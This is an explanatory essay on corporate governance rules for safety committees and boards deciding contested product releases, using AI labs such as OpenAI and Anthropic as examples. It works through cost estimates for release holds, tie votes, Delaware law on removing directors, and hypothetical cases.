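Companies are most likely to skip the review of a product that looks like a small update, but these products need review too. GPT-6.1 Astra's version number suggests a minor revision, yet it did worse on OpenAI's alignment tests than earlier models had. The committee or its staff should therefore decide what counts as a small change, rather than the people who want to ship the product. A software company can also build the approval into its release system, so that nobody can release a new model to customers until the committee's chair has entered a code. To bypass the committee, even the chief executive would then have to ask someone to break the rule openly.

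### When the committee itself is split

A safety committee can divide just as a board can, but few of the documents that create these committees provide for it.

| Document | What happens if members disagree |
|---|---|
| Template charter for clinical trials (DAMOCLES, 2005) | Members try to agree and can vote if they fail |
| California Attorney General's agreement with OpenAI | No rule |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | The chair of the Safety Advisory Group has the final say within that group, but there is no rule for the board's committee |
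| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | No rule |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | If the case rests largely on competitors' risks, either the board or the Trust can withhold approval |

DAMOCLES, a British research project, published its template in *The Lancet*. It suggests that the chair encourage agreement and give an opinion last, so that other members don't simply follow. It also advises committees not to tell a trial's organisers how the vote went, because a close vote could reveal how well the drug is working. A company has no such secret to protect, so its board should ask for the count. A release that the committee approved by two votes to one deserves more attention than one it approved unanimously after checking the evidence.

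Anthropic's rule settles a disagreement between the board and the Trust, but not a disagreement within either body. A divided board would normally follow its majority, so two alarmed directors out of seven would lose unless the trustees shared their view.

OpenAI's published rules don't settle whether a model can be released if the safety committee's vote is tied. The committee had four members when OpenAI made it independent of management in September 2024, and Delaware's default is that a committee acts by a majority of the members present. A two-to-two vote would therefore neither approve a release nor halt it. The company would have to wait if it needs the committee's approval, but it could go ahead if the committee has to act to stop the release. The agreement with California gives the committee both powers without specifying which one governs a tie. The answer may be in the contract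 between the nonprofit and the company, or in the 2024 resolution that set out the committee's authority, but OpenAI has published neither.

With the error rates from the earlier calculation, a committee of four would stop 92 percent of dangerous releases and 18 percent of safe ones if a tie blocks a release. If a tie lets the release through, it would stop 65 percent of dangerous ones and 3 percent of safe ones. A board could avoid ties by appointing an odd number of members, but one absence would make them possible again. It would be safer to put a rule for ties in the committee's charter. For example, a tie could hold the release for 30 days while a named outside reviewer examines the point that divides the members.

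## A complete rule for a seven-member board, tried on four cases

The board of seven could combine these tools in a single rule. The example below uses the error rates and costs from the earlier calculation, and a board with different figures would need different numbers in its rule.

### The model rule

1. Management gives every director the proposal and the test results 14 days before a release vote. Only the full board can approve a release, and approval takes four votes however many directors attend.
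2. Any director who describes a specific danger can require a written reply within five days and a report from an outside reviewer within ten.
3. Any three directors can start a 30-day hold at any time before the release. They must sign a statement of the danger and of what would settle the question.
4. Three directors can renew a hold for another 30 days, up to twice, if they have new evidence or the reviewer supports more time. The reviewer decides whether the evidence is new.
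5. During a hold, the company can release the product only if five directors vote for it and the company publishes their reasons first.
6. When a hold expires, the board votes again within three days. Nobody can start another hold over the same danger without new evidence.
7. For a year after a director uses any of these powers, nobody can remove that director, or leave them off the list of candidates for re-election, without the consent of a named outsider.
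8. Changing this rule takes five votes.

The 14 days' notice leaves time for an outside review before the vote, so one worried director can get an answer without delaying anything. Because 79 percent of safe products will draw an objection from at least one director, the company should expect nine or ten reviews a year. If each costs $100,000, the reviews will cost about $1 million a year, compared with $20 million for a month's delay. A review is also the two alarmed directors' best chance of winning a third signature.

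Thirty days is only a default, and the board should change it if its usual tests take longer. Scientific American reported that a US executive order of June 2026 also uses 30 days, asking AI companies to voluntarily share new models with the government for up to that long before a wider release. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the draft order allowed 90 days, and some industry officials pushed for 14.

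As in American merger reviews, the time limit should start running only when the testers have the product and the data. Similarly, under the California Attorney General's agreement with OpenAI, the company's nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before consenting to certain changes, and a notice that leaves out required information doesn't count as filed.

With two renewals, a hold can last 90 days. *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) recommends that a company's finance chief model a delay of that length before the board approves a launch, including which bills would continue and what would happen to pay. The board needs to know in advance whether 90 days would bankrupt the company, because if so, directors will be afraid to start a hold.

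Going ahead during a hold takes five votes, so at least one of the three objectors must change sides. An objector can't withdraw a signature to end the hold, which gives the majority less reason to pressure one of them privately. Publishing the reasons first prevents a chief executive from proceeding and explaining later, as Sharma warns could happen.

The vote after a hold needs only the ordinary four votes, so the three objectors can't stop a release for good.

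### What the rule costs in a year

Suppose the company makes twelve releases a year and all of them are safe. Three or more directors will object to about 15 percent of them, so the company should expect about 1.8 false holds and a total of 53 days of delay across all its products. If one director could start a hold, the company should expect about 9.5 false holds and 284 days of delay.

| Assumptions | Three directors start a hold | One director starts a hold |
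|---|---|---|
| Independent judgments, 30-day hold | 1.8 holds, 53 days | 9.5 holds, 284 days |
| All seven follow one briefing half the time, 30-day hold | 2.1 holds, 63 days | 5.9 holds, 178 days |
| Independent judgments, 10-day hold | 1.8 holds, 18 days | 9.5 holds, 95 days |

These figures assume that every hold lasts its full term and nobody renews it. If the directors renewed one false hold in five, the 53 days would become 64.

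At $20 million a month, the three-director rule costs about $36 million a year. If one release in 1,000 is dangerous, and the company would otherwise release everything, the holds prevent about $930 million of expected harm a year. Letting one director start a hold would prevent another $27 million of expected harm but cost another $154 million.

The one-director rule looks cheaper when directors share a briefing, but the board then also has fewer separate chances to notice a real danger.

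A 10-day hold costs a third as much as a 30-day one, but it may leave too little time for the tests. Thirty days of testing would find 80 percent of real dangers. When exactly three directors object, the 10-day hold is better if its tests would find at least 64 percent.

The expected cost of false holds rises most when a release would prevent harm. If one of the twelve is a security update, and each month without it costs $200 million, mostly in damage to customers, that one product raises the expected cost from $36 million a year to $62 million. OpenAI made a similar argument in June 2026 about the government's request to stagger a release. According to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, the company said such a process keeps the best tools from "cyber defenders", among others, but agreed to the request as a short-term step.

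For an urgent release, the board could shorten the hold to three days, which would cost the same $20 million as a month's hold on an ordinary product. During the hold, it could also give the update to the customers who need it most. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were already giving some models to selected partners first.

A company can estimate its own cost of delay from past pauses. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites experts who thought OpenAI had spent $4 million to $15 million on computing to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI said its new safeguards would increase the computing needed for parts of its training by an average of 20 percent. Precautions adopted after a pause can therefore cost more than the pause, so the board should record the two costs separately.

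### A true alarm with thin evidence

The company wants to launch a gas heater with a new controller. On day 3 of the notice period, one director notices that two of the 300 heaters in a home trial relit themselves after a power cut. The director can't explain why and asks for a review. On day 8 management replies that both homes had old wiring, and that 40 simulated power cuts caused no problems. On day 13 the reviewer reports that the cause is unknown, but that a three-week test with 1,000 simulated cuts could probably settle it.

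On day 14 the board votes four to three for release, and the three objectors start a hold. On day 16 management asks to go ahead despite the hold, because shops have cleared space for the heater. The request gets four votes, one short of the five it needs. By day 36 the heater has relit itself four times in 1,000 cuts, and the board votes seven to nothing to withdraw it. Management's 40 cuts had about an 85 percent chance of missing a fault this rare.

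The rule worked here because two colleagues joined the director who noticed the problem. If only one had joined, the heater would have gone on sale on day 14. Too few directors are more likely to object when the evidence is thin. If each director noticed only 40 percent of dangers instead of 70 percent, three or more would object to just 58 percent of dangerous products instead of 97 percent.

If the test equipment had broken down, the reviewer could have supported a renewal. If the test had found nothing, the board would have voted again on day 44 and probably released the heater. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported a real delay without proof of danger. OpenAI slowed work on the model because it could not "rule out" critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's framework required the delay, so the safety researchers didn't have to win a vote.

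### A sincere director who objects to everything

Another director honestly believes that the company never tests its products enough. Every month, this director describes a danger on day 3, gets a reply on day 8 and a review on day 13, and loses the vote six to one on day 14. The product goes on sale on time. The company pays for twelve reviews a year, though some can be short because the reviewer has already answered the same point.

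The problem is that this director will also sign any hold that two others want. False holds would then rise from 1.8 a year to 4.1, with 124 days of delay, because only two of the other six directors need to be wrong. The rule needs another clause:

9. If a director has objected to more than half of the last twelve releases, their signature counts towards a hold only if the reviewer agrees that the danger is worth testing.

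An ordinary director, who objects to 20 percent of safe products, would fall under this clause by chance only about 0.4 percent of the time. Repeated warnings about a fault that nobody has fixed, like Boisjoly's about the O-rings, should count as one objection.

The director can still request reviews and vote. If the reviewer never supported the director's signature, three of the other six members would have to sign for a hold, and the company would expect about 1.2 false holds a year. The reviewer should assess each danger afresh, because someone who is usually wrong may still find a real fault.

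### Two directors against the whole programme

Two directors want the company to stop making gas heaters. They can't start a hold alone, but they will support anyone else's. On day 14 a third director has an honest doubt about a pump, and the two sign immediately. On day 20 the reviewer finds that the pump is safe. The third director is convinced and votes with the other four on day 21 to go ahead, five to two. The company publishes the reasons that day and starts selling the heater on day 22.

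The two then stay away from meetings, but the other five make a quorum and can still produce four votes. The two also refuse to approve releases in writing, so the board has to meet, but it can do so by phone. They can't start another hold over the pump.

The two directors could still cause a lot of delay. Without the clause on frequent objectors, each false alarm by any of the other five directors would lead to a hold. The company could expect 8.1 holds a year, or 242 days of delay if every hold ran its full term, which is nearly as bad as letting one director start a hold. With the clause, the two need the reviewer's support once they have objected to seven of the last twelve releases. If the reviewer never supported them, the expected number of holds would fall to 0.7 a year, or 21 days of delay.

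Five votes can end any hold, so the two can delay a release only while at least one other director is unsure about it. Their objection to the whole programme may still be reasonable. The board should consider it once, with a separate outside review, instead of at every launch.

### A majority that tries to replace the objectors

Four directors will receive a bonus if a new heater goes on sale by day 40. On day 14 the other three start a hold, which runs until day 44. On day 16 the four vote to go ahead, but they need a fifth vote.

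On day 17 the chair suggests adding two seats to the board. The Delaware Code's *Vacancies and newly created directorships* (2012) normally lets sitting directors fill new seats themselves, so two friendly appointments would give the majority six votes out of nine and defeat the rule within days. The plan fails because the company's charter fixes the number of directors at seven, and section 141(b) of the Delaware Code requires a charter amendment to change a number set in the charter.

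On day 18 the four try to repeal the requirement for five votes. That requirement is also in the charter, so under section 242(b)(4) of the Delaware Code (2017) directors can't remove it with fewer than five votes. The four can't dismiss their colleagues either, and shrinking the board may not let them do so. Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* notes that in 2010 the Court of Chancery struck down a proposed bylaw that would have shrunk another company's board.

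On day 20 the four ask the largest stockholder, who has 60 percent of the votes, to remove one of the objectors. This route is the hardest to close, and a bylaw can't do it. In 2017 the Court of Chancery rejected a Nutrisystem bylaw that required more than a majority of stockholders' votes to remove a director (National Law Review, 2017). A charter clause that simply required an outsider's consent might fail for the same reason.

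Stockholders usually need cause to remove a director who serves a staggered term, but the director can lose that protection before the term ends. In *Roven v. Cotter*, a director elected to a three-year term in 1987 sued to stop a change that would let stockholders remove him early without cause, and the Court of Chancery ruled against him.

A company has two better options. Its large stockholders can sign a contract not to vote for a removal without the outsider's consent. Or the company can create a special class of shares, give it to an outside body, and let that body elect some of the directors. Under section 141(k), only holders of that class can then remove those directors without cause. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes such an arrangement, in which the Trust alone holds the company's Class T shares.

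In this case the stockholder has signed such a contract. The outsider asks whether the company would want to remove the director if there had been no hold, and refuses consent on day 30. On day 44 the hold expires, and the board votes four to three to release the heater, but the majority does not get its bonus. Replacing the objectors would have taken longer than waiting for the hold to end, as the protection was designed to ensure.

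If the reviewer thinks the danger is real, the three could renew the hold until day 104, but after that the same four directors could still release the heater. A company whose product could kill thousands should require five votes for release then too.

Directors can also give up their seats under pressure, without anyone formally removing them. Stokel-Walker (2026) recalls in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. He returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. An independent review found that the board dismissed him because of a breakdown in trust, not a concern about safety. But directors with a safety concern could face the same pressure, and the model rule would do little to protect them.

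### Three directors instead of seven

On a three-member board, the only possible minority is one person. If one member objects and the other two have looked and found nothing, the chance of danger is about one in 2,000, which is enough to justify a delay. One director should therefore be able to start a hold.

If each hold lasted 30 days, the company could expect 5.9 false holds and 176 days of delay a year. A 10-day hold would reduce the delay to 59 days, close to the figure for the board of seven. The objector could extend the hold to 30 days only with the reviewer's support. The other two directors could go ahead early only if the reviewer agreed, since otherwise they could end any hold immediately.

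Adding a fourth member changes the answer. If one of the four objects, the chance of danger is about one in 5,400, which is too low to justify a delay. If two object, it is about one in 580, which is high enough. On these figures, a four-person panel should require two members to start a hold. Fortune (2025) described OpenAI's safety committee as a panel of this size.

### A board controlled by its founder

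Suppose the founder chose four of the seven directors and can dismiss them at any time. Those directors' votes for release may reflect little more than what the founder wants. The simplest solution is to treat the three independent directors as a three-member board. One of them could start a 10-day hold, two could start a 30-day hold, and two would have to support going ahead early. The founder would also have to sign the contract that protects the independent directors from removal.

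Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic's founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general stockholder matters, but that the Trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. Under the model rule, three of the Trust's four directors could start a hold, and the other four directors on the board couldn't end it early.

However, the company must first bring the release to the board. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to do so in Anthropic's prospectus. Someone must also be able to enforce the arrangement. Sharma notes that outside stockholders can enforce the trust agreement only if they have held at least 10 percent of a defined set of votes for a year, though the trustees have separate rights to enforce it.

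If a founder won't share any power, an outsider who attends board meetings without a vote can at least hear the objections. OpenAI added such an observer to its company's board in September 2026, when Paul Christiano joined its nonprofit's board. He and Zico Kolter are now the two directors who serve only on the nonprofit's board.

### Decisions that can't wait a day

A company may discover at midnight that attackers are using a flaw in its software, and have a repair that nobody has fully tested. It can't give 14 days' notice. The board should keep at least four directors and one reviewer on call, so that it can always assemble a quorum by phone. Written approval wouldn't work if even one director was asleep.

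Any two of the directors on call could start a 12-hour hold. If delay costs $200 million a month, 12 hours costs about $3.3 million. Even if a hold that short would find only one real danger in ten, it is worthwhile when the chance of disaster is above about one in 3,000. During the hold, the company could send the repair to 1 percent of customers and check that the repair is reversible. The full board should vote within a week on whether to keep the repair, and those who approved it should give their reasons in writing.

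Stopping a product that is already in use should be easier. One director on call could suspend sales or access for 12 hours, and an ordinary majority could extend the suspension. If switching the product off could hurt people, as with software that runs a hospital, the board should decide in advance who can do it and how.

### Signs that the rule is failing

A few false holds don't show that the rule is too strict. In a year with twelve safe releases, five or more false holds would happen by chance only about 2 percent of the time. A year with no false holds would happen about 15 percent of the time, but 24 safe releases in a row without one would happen only about 2 percent of the time.

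The board should also count delays that nobody calls a hold. Counting only formal requests would have missed most of the delays Kolter described in the testimony quoted by Not For Private Gain.

The warning levels below are starting points, and a board should adjust them to its own number of releases.

| What to count | Warning level | What may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Too many releases stopped** | | |
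| Holds on products that proved safe | Five in twelve releases | Directors object too easily or sign for their allies |
| Holds signed by the same two directors | More than half | Two people are trying to block the programme |
| Renewals that produced no new test result | Two in a row | The reviewer is too ready to grant more time |
| Products that managers dropped before a board vote | A rise two years running | Staff expect a block and have stopped proposing things |
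| **Too few releases stopped** | | |
| Releases in a row without a hold | 24 | Directors are afraid to object or all rely on one briefing |
| Releases that never came to the board | One | Management is deciding which products need a vote |
| Holds that ended before the company published its reasons | One | The majority is ignoring the rule |
| Days from the start of a hold to the first test | More than seven | Management is waiting for the hold to expire, or the objectors have no test in mind |
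| Reviews completed without data the reviewer had asked for | Two in a year | The reviewer is seeing only what management wants |
| Directors who left within two years of objecting | Twice the rate for other directors | Objecting costs people their seats |
| Serious dangers found after release that no director had raised | One | Directors aren't checking for themselves, since seven independent ones would all miss a danger only about once in 4,600 times |
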